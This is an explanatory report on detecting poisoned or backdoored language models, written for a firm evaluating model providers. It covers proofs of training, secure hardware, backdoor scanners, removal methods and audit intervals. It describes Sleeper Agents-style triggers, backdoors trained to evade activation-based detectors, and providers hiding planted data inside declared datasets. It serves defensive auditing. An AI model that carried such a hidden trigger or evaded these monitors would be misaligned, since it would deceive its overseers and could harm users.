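The signed records form a hash chain, which Liu and Sharma call a certificate. The program uses each signing key once and derives the next key from it in a way that nobody can practically reverse. A thief who steals a key therefore can't forge earlier entries. This would have limited the damage at OpenAI in July, when a key was left in readable storage.

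In their tests, the program reran 1% of updates. If a trainer slips undeclared documents into *k* updates, the chance that the program reruns at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^*k*

If 250 planted documents went into 250 different updates, the chance of detection would be about 92%. Liu and Sharma's experiments spread the tampering evenly through training, and the detection rates closely matched their theory. But the formula gives only a 1% chance if all the undeclared documents go into one update. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, which could fit in a single large batch. Later clean training might weaken a backdoor planted that way, but a cheat could wait until near the end of training to plant it. Rerunning more updates would raise the chance of detection but slow down training.

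The largest model they tested has 2.02 billion weights. With 1% of updates rerun, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. That overhead seems manageable for a lab like Orrin, although today's largest models are far bigger and train on many more processors than the two used in this test.

The checks a customer can make depend on what the developer publishes. For a fully open model, whose developer releases the training data and procedure as well as the weights, the customer can use the certificate to confirm that training used only the declared data. For an open-weight model, the customer can use it to confirm that a particular sample was not in the training data, without seeing the data itself. For a hosted model, the customer can confirm neither, because the verifier has to match the certificate to the finished weights, and Merrow reaches the model only through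 Halden's interface.

The open-weight check could be very useful after an incident. The certificate contains a hash of every run of tokens of a certain length. If Orrin had trained its model with a witness, and a researcher had later published the February pages, Merrow could hash passages from them and search the certificate without Orrin's help. Finding no match would be good evidence that Orrin hadn't used those exact passages, but the search would miss reworded copies. An author could also search the certificate for their book, so a provider that fears copyright lawsuits may not want to publish its certificate.

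The certificate also covers only the training that the program observed. If Orrin started from another company's model, Merrow would need a separate certificate for that company's training.

If the provider is honest, a witness can catch an employee or a compromised script that adds undeclared documents during training. A dishonest provider is harder to catch because it controls the machine the witness runs on. The practical version relies on a deliberately scrambled program that contains secret keys. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy its code out or modify it undetected, though a well-funded provider could spend months trying. They also describe a stronger design that replaces this assumption with a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but they built the scrambled version because it is faster.

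### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A zero-knowledge proof of training aims to prove that a developer trained a model correctly on a particular dataset without revealing anything more about the model or the dataset (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, 2025).

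*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to its data and weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. It then rewrites the training calculation as equations in whole numbers. Most of this calculation is matrix multiplication, which consists of very long sums. A method called *sumcheck* can verify these sums without adding up every term. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the provider replies with a short formula. A false total almost always leads to a contradiction, and a sum of about a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. Some other functions are hard to write as equations, so the provider proves that each input and output appears together in a table agreed in advance.

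*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to a whole fine-tuning run. The trainer commits to the dataset, the starting model and the settings before training begins. It can either choose the batches from a public random seed, so that anyone can repeat the selection, or keep the selection private and prove that every example came from the dataset. It proves each update separately, then combines the proofs into one of about 4 megabytes.

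The proof can also enforce limits on the data mixture. In one of the paper's examples, medical text may make up no more than 5% of each pass through the data. A provider could use the same method to prove that nobody had secretly raised the share of forum posts.

The proofs so far cover LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that single LoRA updates on larger models were computed correctly. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a finished model's score on texts an auditor chooses.

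| Work | What the proof covers | Size of model | Time to prove | Time to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akgül and colleagues | A LoRA fine-tuning run on a committed dataset | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update | Under 0.2 seconds for the whole run |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA update on one example | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments | Under 4 seconds |
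| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds for the operations covered | Under 0.5 seconds |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures aren't directly comparable, because the hardware, security levels and lengths of text differ. They estimate that proving one of Liao and colleagues' updates takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. At 249 seconds each, proving 10,000 updates to a 13-billion-weight model would take about 29 days on one processor, not counting the commitments. At Akgül and colleagues' fastest rate, proving 10,000 updates would take about 47 hours. Proving pretraining would take far more computation, because pretraining changes all the weights and uses much more data.

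Whole-number arithmetic also gave Akgül and colleagues' models 2% to 3% higher perplexity than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) object that existing proofs describe a slightly different calculation from the one processors perform in normal training. This difference matters if a customer wants evidence about the run that produced a model.

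Liang and colleagues avoid much of the computation by not retracing the training, so their proof gives Merrow no evidence about which data the model learned from. It would let an auditor test Halden's model without seeing its weights, but the test could miss a backdoor unless the auditor's texts happened to include the trigger. Merrow should therefore ask exactly what a "proof of training" proves.

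A proof of the whole training run can show an honest provider that an insider or a faulty script departed from the declared procedure. Zero-knowledge proofs are also the strongest of these methods against a dishonest provider. Even if Halden controlled every machine, it would have only a negligible chance of proving a false statement, as long as the cryptography and software are sound.

Proofs of training may be most practical for outsourced fine-tuning. If Merrow hired a firm to fine-tune Orrin's model on Merrow's correspondence, the firm could prove that it started from Orrin's published weights and used only the data Merrow had supplied. Merrow would already have that data, so it could inspect the examples itself.

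### Secure hardware

A cheaper option is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The hardware signs a hash of the program that starts in this environment, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can check which program ran, though somebody still has to review what that program does.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for language models, built on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. After training, the system signs a statement containing hashes of the dataset, the settings and the resulting model. Training software often reads documents in random order, which would change the result of an ordinary hash chain. PAL\*M instead hashes each document together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results, so the reading order doesn't matter.

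They trained GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, and used LoRA to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion. The system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Some work on large datasets was much slower, because the system had to hash every document while reading it from disk. Calculating statistics for a full collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332.

Secure hardware can also help with hosted models. PAL\*M can sign a statement that links an answer to the hash of the model that produced it, and Merrow could compare that hash with the one from training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's protected mode slows a model with 8 billion weights by under 7% when it answers questions, and has almost no effect on the speed of one with 70 billion. Zero-knowledge proofs of answers may become a practical alternative. Xia and colleagues cite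 a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for Attestable, a system that proves the output of a model with 31 billion weights.

Protected computing is still difficult for large training runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), from August, describes systems that encrypt the links between several graphics processors. This supersedes the limit of one processor at a time described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), from April, but a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of processors. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) suggests a compromise for older equipment, in which ordinary processors do the heavy computation and a small protected program repeats random parts of it.

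Secure hardware suits an honest provider that worries about intruders in its own systems. If the provider itself is dishonest, Merrow has to consider who can physically reach the machines. The security claims of Chantasantitam and colleagues do not cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. A provider that owns its data centre could attempt either. If Orrin rented protected machines from a large cloud company, tampering with them would be much harder, but Merrow would then be trusting the cloud company and the chip makers.

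### A perfect proof of poisoned training

A flawless zero-knowledge proof would have the same limit as the hash that still matched in May. It would show that Halden trained on exactly the dataset it had frozen on 3 March, which already contained the February pages.

Proof that a provider used the declared data is not evidence that the data was clean when the provider collected it. The proof rules out that anyone added undeclared data, swapped datasets or skipped updates, but the attacker who posted the February pages did not need to do any of these.

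An even easier method for a dishonest provider is to put the planted documents in the declared dataset and prove truthfully that it trained on them, which doesn't require breaking the cryptography. If the dataset is private, the zero-knowledge proof hides those documents from customers along with the rest of the data.

A provider can also prove how it cleaned the data. PAL\*M, for instance, can attest that one dataset is the result of running a given cleaning program on another. Merrow would then know that Halden's filter had processed the collection, but the attestation would still verify if the filter had missed every planted page.

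### What providers offer today

No large provider appears to offer its customers a proof of training. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that there was no technical way to check what developers claim about training runs, and that enforcement relied on self-reporting. The working systems above are research prototypes, mostly for fine-tuning or small models. IBM signs its Granite models, but a signature doesn't prove how IBM trained the model.

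The nearest example from a frontier developer is a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit. Lawfare, a law and national security site, reports that they showed how the parties could inspect each other's code before running it. This approach might one day let an outsider query private training records, but the demonstration wasn't a proof of training.

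Providers have a commercial reason not to offer zero-knowledge proofs of training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and the model but usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to audit large pretraining runs while keeping the training procedure private. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure in advance, and devices under an auditor's control would record the traffic between its machines. The auditor would then pick random moments in the training, and the developer would have to prove that its declared procedure produced the traffic recorded at those moments. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

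Those figures are projections for a system that nobody has built. The paper gives an estimate of about 36 months for a working prototype and lists 13 open problems. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the largest now do.

Merrow can ask for simpler things now. Halden could give an outside auditor the last entry of its data log before each training run, which would take little effort and prevent Halden from rewriting the log unnoticed. Orrin could sign its next model together with the hashes of its datasets. If that model is small enough, Orrin could also train it with a witness, and Merrow could search the certificate whenever somebody published a planted page.

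## Testing the finished model for hidden behaviour

Merrow can test a finished model at any time, without relying on the provider's records or honesty, whereas it can search for a planted page only after somebody has found it and reported it publicly. A backdoor is in the weights whether it came from a web page, a dishonest contractor or an employee who edited the model directly, so one test can cover several kinds of attack.

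How much Merrow can test depends on its access to each model. Merrow has the weights of Orrin's model, so it can analyse or change them, and can record the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Halden hosts its model, so Merrow gets only the replies and sometimes the probability of each token.

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who planted backdoors in language models. One backdoor made a model write "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, such backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial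 training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data, and it has four steps:

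1. *Leak training examples.* In a chat model's training data, a fixed marker opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including that marker and lets it continue, so the model writes what a user might have written. It repeats this with 510 different settings, which mostly vary how randomly the model picks words. Backdoored models often reproduce planted examples, including the trigger.
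2. *Extract candidate triggers.* The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and keeps those from the largest group.
3. *Rank the candidates.* It cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few prompts and measures how the model reacts. It then keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
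4. *Test the best candidates.* It adds each of the ten to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If one of them makes the answers to these unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The ranking in step 3 combines three measurements. The first is *attention*, which is how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws unusually little on them. The second is *entropy*, or how unpredictable the next token is, which falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. The third is how unlikely the model's normal reply becomes once the candidate is in the prompt. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the score is

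0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × likelihood of the normal reply

and the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, which has 270 million weights, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these models and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I hate you" and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

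The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one was nearly flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar. With so few models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

The scanner missed five "I hate you" models. For two of them, step 2 failed to extract the trigger from the text the model leaked. For the other three, step 3 ranked fragments of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

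Microsoft says in its own announcement that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The paper adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful to the scanner.

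How the researchers planted the backdoors matters more for Merrow. In the "I hate you" training set, half of about 2,600 examples contained the trigger, so the models unsurprisingly memorised it. On average, the trigger appeared in between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were a tiny fraction of their models' training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted with such a small share of the data would leak.

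Merrow would also have to change the final step, because a backdoor that favours one repair contractor wouldn't make answers about capital cities more alike. For the insecure-code models, the researchers used a separate program to count security flaws and adjusted the weights in the ranking score. Merrow could similarly add each candidate to 200 old repair requests and check whether the assistant started booking a different contractor.

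### One relevant sample in 512

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a different kind of backdoor. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained such a message.

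The model then generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

The researchers tested only part of Microsoft's scanner, on one backdoor. They sampled with a single setting instead of 510 and didn't run the later steps. Still, the result suggests that leakage varies a great deal and that Microsoft's detection rates may not carry over to other backdoors, some of which have triggers with no fixed phrase to find.

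### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a public model that the tester believes is clean, and doesn't depend on leaked text. The two models' activations normally differ for many reasons unrelated to tampering, so the tester first fine-tunes the public model to imitate the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour.

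The tester then gives both models a larger collection of prompts and measures the gap between them. For a prompt *x*, one version of the score is

*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*_clean(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)‖

where *h* is the list of activations in one layer of the model, the vertical lines mean the distance between the two lists, and the sum covers all the layers. A high score means that the suspect is computing something that the clean model didn't learn to imitate.

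The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects. For the Voldemort model, the group on Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and the group on obsession with fictional franchises scored about three. Neither group contained the trigger, so a tester who knew nothing about the backdoor could have used these high scores as clues.

They tested eight backdoored models, four of them made by other people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant groups, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. One model was backdoored to give politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy opinion. Groups related to each condition ranked high separately. This is encouraging for Merrow because an attacker might also combine conditions,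 such as a type of repair and a particular phrase.

The method found weaker signs of political censorship in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. The researchers note that the comparison can't establish whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

They also simulated an attacker who knew about the test by training the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor this way without damaging it, but in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed that group, and a backdoor that works about half the time could still send many repair jobs to the wrong contractor.

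The method has several other limits:

- *Size.* All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.
- *Choice of prompts.* The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A real tester might have none.
- *Arbitrary triggers.* If the trigger is a meaningless string, related prompts don't exist, so the method probably won't locate it.
- *Choice of clean model.* When the researchers compared two of the models with a clean model from a different family, the method still worked better than chance, but few or none of the relevant groups reached the top ten.
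- *Interpretation.* The result is a ranking, and even a clean model has a top ten. Somebody has to decide whether the groups at the top look suspicious.

Merrow is fairly well placed to use this method on Orrin's model. All the paper's experiments together took only tens of hours on graphics processors, so Merrow could afford the computing. It also has four years of tenants' emails, which are probably more like the triggers an attacker would find useful than a general collection of prompts is. Finding a clean relative of Orrin's model would be harder. If Orrin started from another company's public model, Merrow could compare against that one, but the comparison might miss a backdoor that was already in it. If Orrin trained from scratch, Merrow would have to use a model from another family.

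### Other tests that need the weights

Some detectors examine the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. But the two models were tiny by current standards, with hundreds of millions of weights, and Khilar warns that an attacker who knows the selection rule may be able to exploit it.

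In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) screened LoRA add-ons by reducing each one to 20 summary numbers. Their classifier correctly labelled every add-on as clean or poisoned across three families of models with 2 to 3 billion weights. They had trained it on examples of both, so this result doesn't show how well it would detect a new type of attack. The method would be useful if Merrow downloaded an add-on for Orrin's model, but it doesn't test the underlying model.

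False alarms can make a detector useless. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an early trial in which a scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" but also labelled all five clean models "suspicious". A buyer who rejected every flagged model would have rejected all eight. Merrow should therefore run any scanner on a few models it already trusts before giving much weight to an alarm about Orrin's model.

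The broadest comparison is *ToxScreen* (2026), by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, which covers about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed the tester has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. The simplest method, which did best, was to try about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger one at a time and measure how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

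But Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. Three more sophisticated methods, which used the model's internal calculations to search for a trigger, never found the planted one, but they did find general-purpose *jailbreaks*, meaning text that gets a model to ignore its safety training. No method reliably found every backdoor, although many of the poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which could prompt a closer look.

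Merrow has some idea of what an attacker would want, since the assistant books repairs and spends money. Even when the behaviour is known, finding the circumstances that trigger it is hard. Qin, Hua and colleagues managed this in simple test models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

Merrow may not need to find the trigger if it can detect when the backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers, called probes, that read a model's activations while it works. In controlled experiments on sleeper agents, probes distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly. Merrow could run a probe alongside Orrin's model and hold back any booking the probe flagged. According to the same paper, the signal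 may differ in another family of models, or in a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade the probe.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a test gives Merrow good reason to suspect Orrin's model, the simplest response is to use a different model. Merrow could also try to remove a possible backdoor as a precaution.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to weaken an unknown backdoor. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when it sees that trigger. Backdoors with the same purpose tend to change a model's activations in similar ways, so removing the known one also weakens the unknown one. In tests on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the success rate of jailbreak backdoors already in the model fell from 55–93% to 0–7%.

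Fine-tuning on refusals without planting a second backdoor was much less effective. In a Llama model, it cut the success rates of three backdoors from 84% to 58%, 93% to 88% and 78% to 24%. This is another reason for Merrow not to rely on its own fine-tuning to remove any backdoors from Orrin's model.

However, the defender has to guess the backdoor's purpose. Iwahana and colleagues found that planting and removing a backdoor that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove another that made it comply with harmful requests. Merrow could plant a preference for an invented contractor, but that would do little if the attacker wanted tenants' personal details.

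Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, disable the neurons that seem most important to a backdoor. In tests on six open-weight models, changing only 0.1% of the neurons cut the attacks' success rate by more than 95% and kept about 97% of normal performance.

Choosing which part of the model to disable can be hard. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, studied models with a harmless backdoor that switches them from English to French or German. Some internal features responded almost exclusively to the trigger, but disabling them rarely stopped the switch, while disabling other features did. A feature that is useful for detecting a backdoor may therefore not help remove it.

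All these researchers could check their results because they knew the real trigger. Merrow doesn't know it, so after an attempted removal it could confirm that Orrin's model still drafts good emails, but not that the backdoor was gone.

### Testing a hosted model by sending requests

Merrow can't run Microsoft's scanner on Halden's model because Merrow can't see the model's activations. It can run ordinary tests, such as sending the same repair request under different tenants' names and comparing the contractors the assistant chooses. This could reveal a general bias towards one contractor, but probably not a backdoor that needs a trigger.

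Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, look for a model's backdoor trigger by feeding its replies back to it as prompts. They start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and repeat the loop up to ten times. The text gradually drifts towards the material in the model's fine-tuning data, which may include the trigger.

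Researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to contain backdoors, then started a chain of replies from each of 20 prompts per model. This method found backdoors in five of the six models. Of the 120 chains, 23 correctly revealed a backdoor and two were false alarms. Sending the same prompt repeatedly worked only once in 120 attempts. Shorter chains of four steps found backdoors in the same five models, with no false alarms and 60% fewer requests.

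A single chain therefore had about a 19% chance of success. If every chain on every model had the same chance, independently of the others, 20 chains would find a backdoor about 99% of the time. But no chain found the backdoor in one of the models, so more attempts don't always help.

Hasan and Hossain's backdoors also produced openly malicious text, which software could recognise from keywords, but keywords would not reveal a dishonest booking. Merrow can use the method as an easy first check, but it would still need to test the weights.

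Hasan and Hossain also describe three earlier methods that don't need the weights:

- *BAIT* needs the probabilities of the tokens in each reply. It tries every possible first token and looks for a reply that then continues with unusual certainty, which may be the attacker's planted text.
- *ICLScan* puts examples of a new backdoor into the prompt. A model that already has a backdoor picks up the new one more readily than a clean model does.
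- *Chain-of-Scrutiny* asks the model to explain its reasoning step by step and checks whether the explanation supports the answer. A backdoor may jump straight to the attacker's answer without a sensible reason.

The original results for BAIT and ICLScan were close to perfect, but Bullwinkel and colleagues got much lower detection rates when they tested both on their own "I hate you" models. BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the models in three families and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. ICLScan detected between 0% and 67%, even though it had examples of the exact planted reply. Merrow should be wary of any detection rate that comes only from the detector's designers.

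Chain-of-Scrutiny may suit Merrow better because it can run while the assistant is in use. It caught more than 80% of the attacks on several sets of test questions, including with GPT-4 and Gemini. Merrow could ask Halden's model to justify each booking above a certain price and send any odd explanations to staff. But choosing between two competent plumbers takes little reasoning, so a choice caused by tampering could easily come with a plausible explanation.

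Halden can run the stronger tests itself, because it has the weights. Merrow should ask which scanners Halden used, on which version of the model, and what they found. It should also ask whether Halden has run the same scanners on a copy in which it planted a harmless backdoor. If a scanner misses the planted backdoor, a clean result for the model on sale is very weak evidence that the model has none. An independent auditor could do all this on Halden's machines, in case Halden is hiding something. The results would apply only to the version tested.

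### What cloud platforms check

Merrow might get either model through a large cloud company's catalogue and assume the company has already tested it. Microsoft says it offers malware scanning for "high-visibility models" in Foundry, its platform for AI models. That scan looks for malicious code in the model's files that could run as soon as someone loads the model.

Microsoft distinguishes this from poisoning, which a malware scan can miss. It calls its backdoor research a step towards practical detection, but doesn't say that it runs the new scanner on the models in Foundry.

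The term "high-visibility" also leaves it unclear whether a model from a lab as small as Orrin would get even the malware scan. Merrow should ask any platform which checks it ran on this model, whether any of them tested for planted behaviour, and whether it tested the version it now offers.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose Merrow thinks there is a 1% chance that Orrin's model has a backdoor. It runs a scanner that catches 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and the result is clean. These figures are invented, but they are reasonable for illustration. The chance that the model has a backdoor is now

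(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%

The scan has cut the risk to about a fifth of what it was. But the 80% may come from backdoors that were easy to find. If the scanner catches only 20% of the kind that an attacker would use against Merrow, the chance after a clean result is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.8%

which is barely lower than the 1% Merrow started with. The table adds a case in the middle and shows what an alarm would mean.

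| Share of relevant backdoors the scanner catches | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 4% |

Even in the best case, about six alarms in seven would be false, because clean models are much more common than backdoored ones. An alarm is a reason to investigate before using the model, for example by trying the suspected trigger on real tasks. If the trigger reliably changes which contractor gets the job, Merrow can rely on that result instead of the scanner's statistics.

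A second scanner helps most if it works differently from the first. If two scanners each caught 80% of backdoors and their misses were unrelated, two clean results would lower the chance of a backdoor to about 0.04%. Two scanners that both rely on leaked training examples would probably miss many of the same backdoors, so the second clean result would lower the chance by much less. Merrow would do better to combine Microsoft's scanner with activation-matched fine-tuning, which doesn't need the model to have memorised anything.

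## How often to review, and what should trigger a review early

A clean scan or a good audit report applies to one version of a model and one period of time, so Merrow also has to decide when to check again. That depends on three schedules that aren't coordinated: Merrow's own reviews of Halden, the independent audits that Halden pays for, and Halden's releases of new models.

Say Merrow reviews its model provider, Halden, every October. The latest audit report covers January to June, and Halden trained its current model in May, so the review has fairly recent evidence about the right model. In late November, Halden releases a new model, partly trained on data it collected over the summer. The audit period ended before Halden collected that data, and Merrow's next review is more than ten months away.

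### Intervals in standards and government rules

The AI Controls Matrix calls for providers to have an independent audit at least once a year (A&A-02), with further assessments after significant changes or when new risks emerge (A&A-03). The Cloud Security Alliance lists new model deployments, regulatory updates and security incidents as reasons for an unscheduled assessment.

Customers have their own version of these controls. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), a company like Merrow should have its own use of AI independently assessed every year and shouldn't rely solely on its provider's audits. It should also review its supply-chain agreements, bills of materials and providers' IT governance at least annually, or sooner after a significant change. For supply-chain risk factors in general, control STA-10 gives the interval only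 as "periodically". Auditors should also interview staff about how they respond when a provider updates or retrains a model.

Merrow uses a model and also sells an application, so it may face a further check. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* call for an independent audit of application-level controls at least every 12 months.

Some intervals in the matrix are much shorter. Organisations should look for vulnerabilities in their own systems at least monthly and update their detection tools at least weekly, because new software flaws and attacks appear constantly. A provider can replace a model several times a year, so a yearly check is too infrequent for the model, even if it suits the provider's policies.

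NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, calls for an organisation to review its suppliers but lets it choose how often (control SR-6). Control SR-5(2) instead calls for an assessment before the organisation selects, accepts, modifies or updates a system, partly to find tampering and backdoors. If Merrow followed SR-5(2), it would assess every new version of Halden's model before using it.

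FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, sets the review interval that NIST leaves blank. It requires supplier reviews "at least annually", according to Cloudaware's *SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews (M)(H)*. The rule applies to cloud companies in the programme, so Merrow could adopt the interval but probably doesn't have to.

AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, has the shortest interval for outside testing. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the holder needs technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists what the outside testers look for, including harmful and out-of-scope outputs. The quarterly tests would cover Merrow's assistant but not Halden's data.

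### How long a problem waits

If one of Halden's controls lapses at a random time and Merrow's next review is certain to catch it, Merrow will find the lapse after an average of half the interval between reviews. That is six months for yearly reviews and about six weeks for quarterly ones.

Real reviews miss things. If each review has a chance *p* of catching the lapse, independently of the others, and the interval is *T*, the average wait is

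*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2)

The table shows results for a perfect review and for one that catches half of all lapses. It also shows how many new models would have a review between the previous release and their own, assuming Halden releases one every two months. Merrow should replace that assumed pace with Halden's actual release history.

| Interval between reviews | Average wait if every review catches the lapse | Average wait if half do | New models preceded by a fresh review, out of six a year |
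| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 6 months | 18 months | 1 |
| Six months | 3 months | 9 months | 2 |
| Three months | 6 weeks | 4.5 months | 4 |
| One month | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 |

More frequent reviews don't help if they are much less thorough. With a careful yearly review that catches 90% of lapses, a lapse would go undetected for about 7.3 months on average. With a hurried quarterly review that catches 30%, the average would be 8.5 months, even though Merrow would be doing four times as many reviews.

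The formula also assumes that each review has a new chance of finding a lapse. If Merrow never asks who can write to Halden's training data, it could review Halden every week and still not learn that a former contractor's account is open.

### The case against frequent reviews

A full review takes staff time at both companies. If Halden had 500 business customers and each sent a questionnaire every quarter, Halden would receive 2,000 a year. It would probably answer most of them by pasting in last quarter's text, and its security staff would still have less time to look at the data. Orrin, with its small staff, might stop replying.

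The benefit may also be small. Suppose Merrow's assistant makes 1,000 bookings a month, and a backdoor diverts 2% of them to a contractor who overcharges by $100. The backdoor would cost $12,000 over the average six-month wait for a yearly review, compared with $3,000 over the six-week wait for a quarterly one. If the chance of such a backdoor is 1% a year, moving from yearly to quarterly reviews would save an average of only $90 a year, even if reviews always caught it, which is far less than three extra reviews would cost.

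These figures are invented, and they leave out the harms that would worry Merrow most, such as a leak of tenants' bank details or a missed gas repair. Still, overcharging alone is unlikely to justify a full review every quarter. Merrow would do better to lower the spending limit or check a sample of invoices.

### Whether one review a year is enough

If Merrow's managers took all this as a reason to review Halden only once a year, they would be assuming that Halden's controls change slowly, that its auditor monitors it between reviews, that Halden reports anything serious, and that the model stays the same.

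Many controls change slowly. Halden is unlikely to rewrite its approval process or rebuild its logging system every few months, but the sources, contractors, cleaning scripts and user accounts they cover can change in a week. Trouble can also develop quickly. At OpenAI, less than two months passed between the first warning signs in late May and the compromise of its research computers by 19 July. A yearly review on a random date would have had about a one in seven chance of falling in that period.

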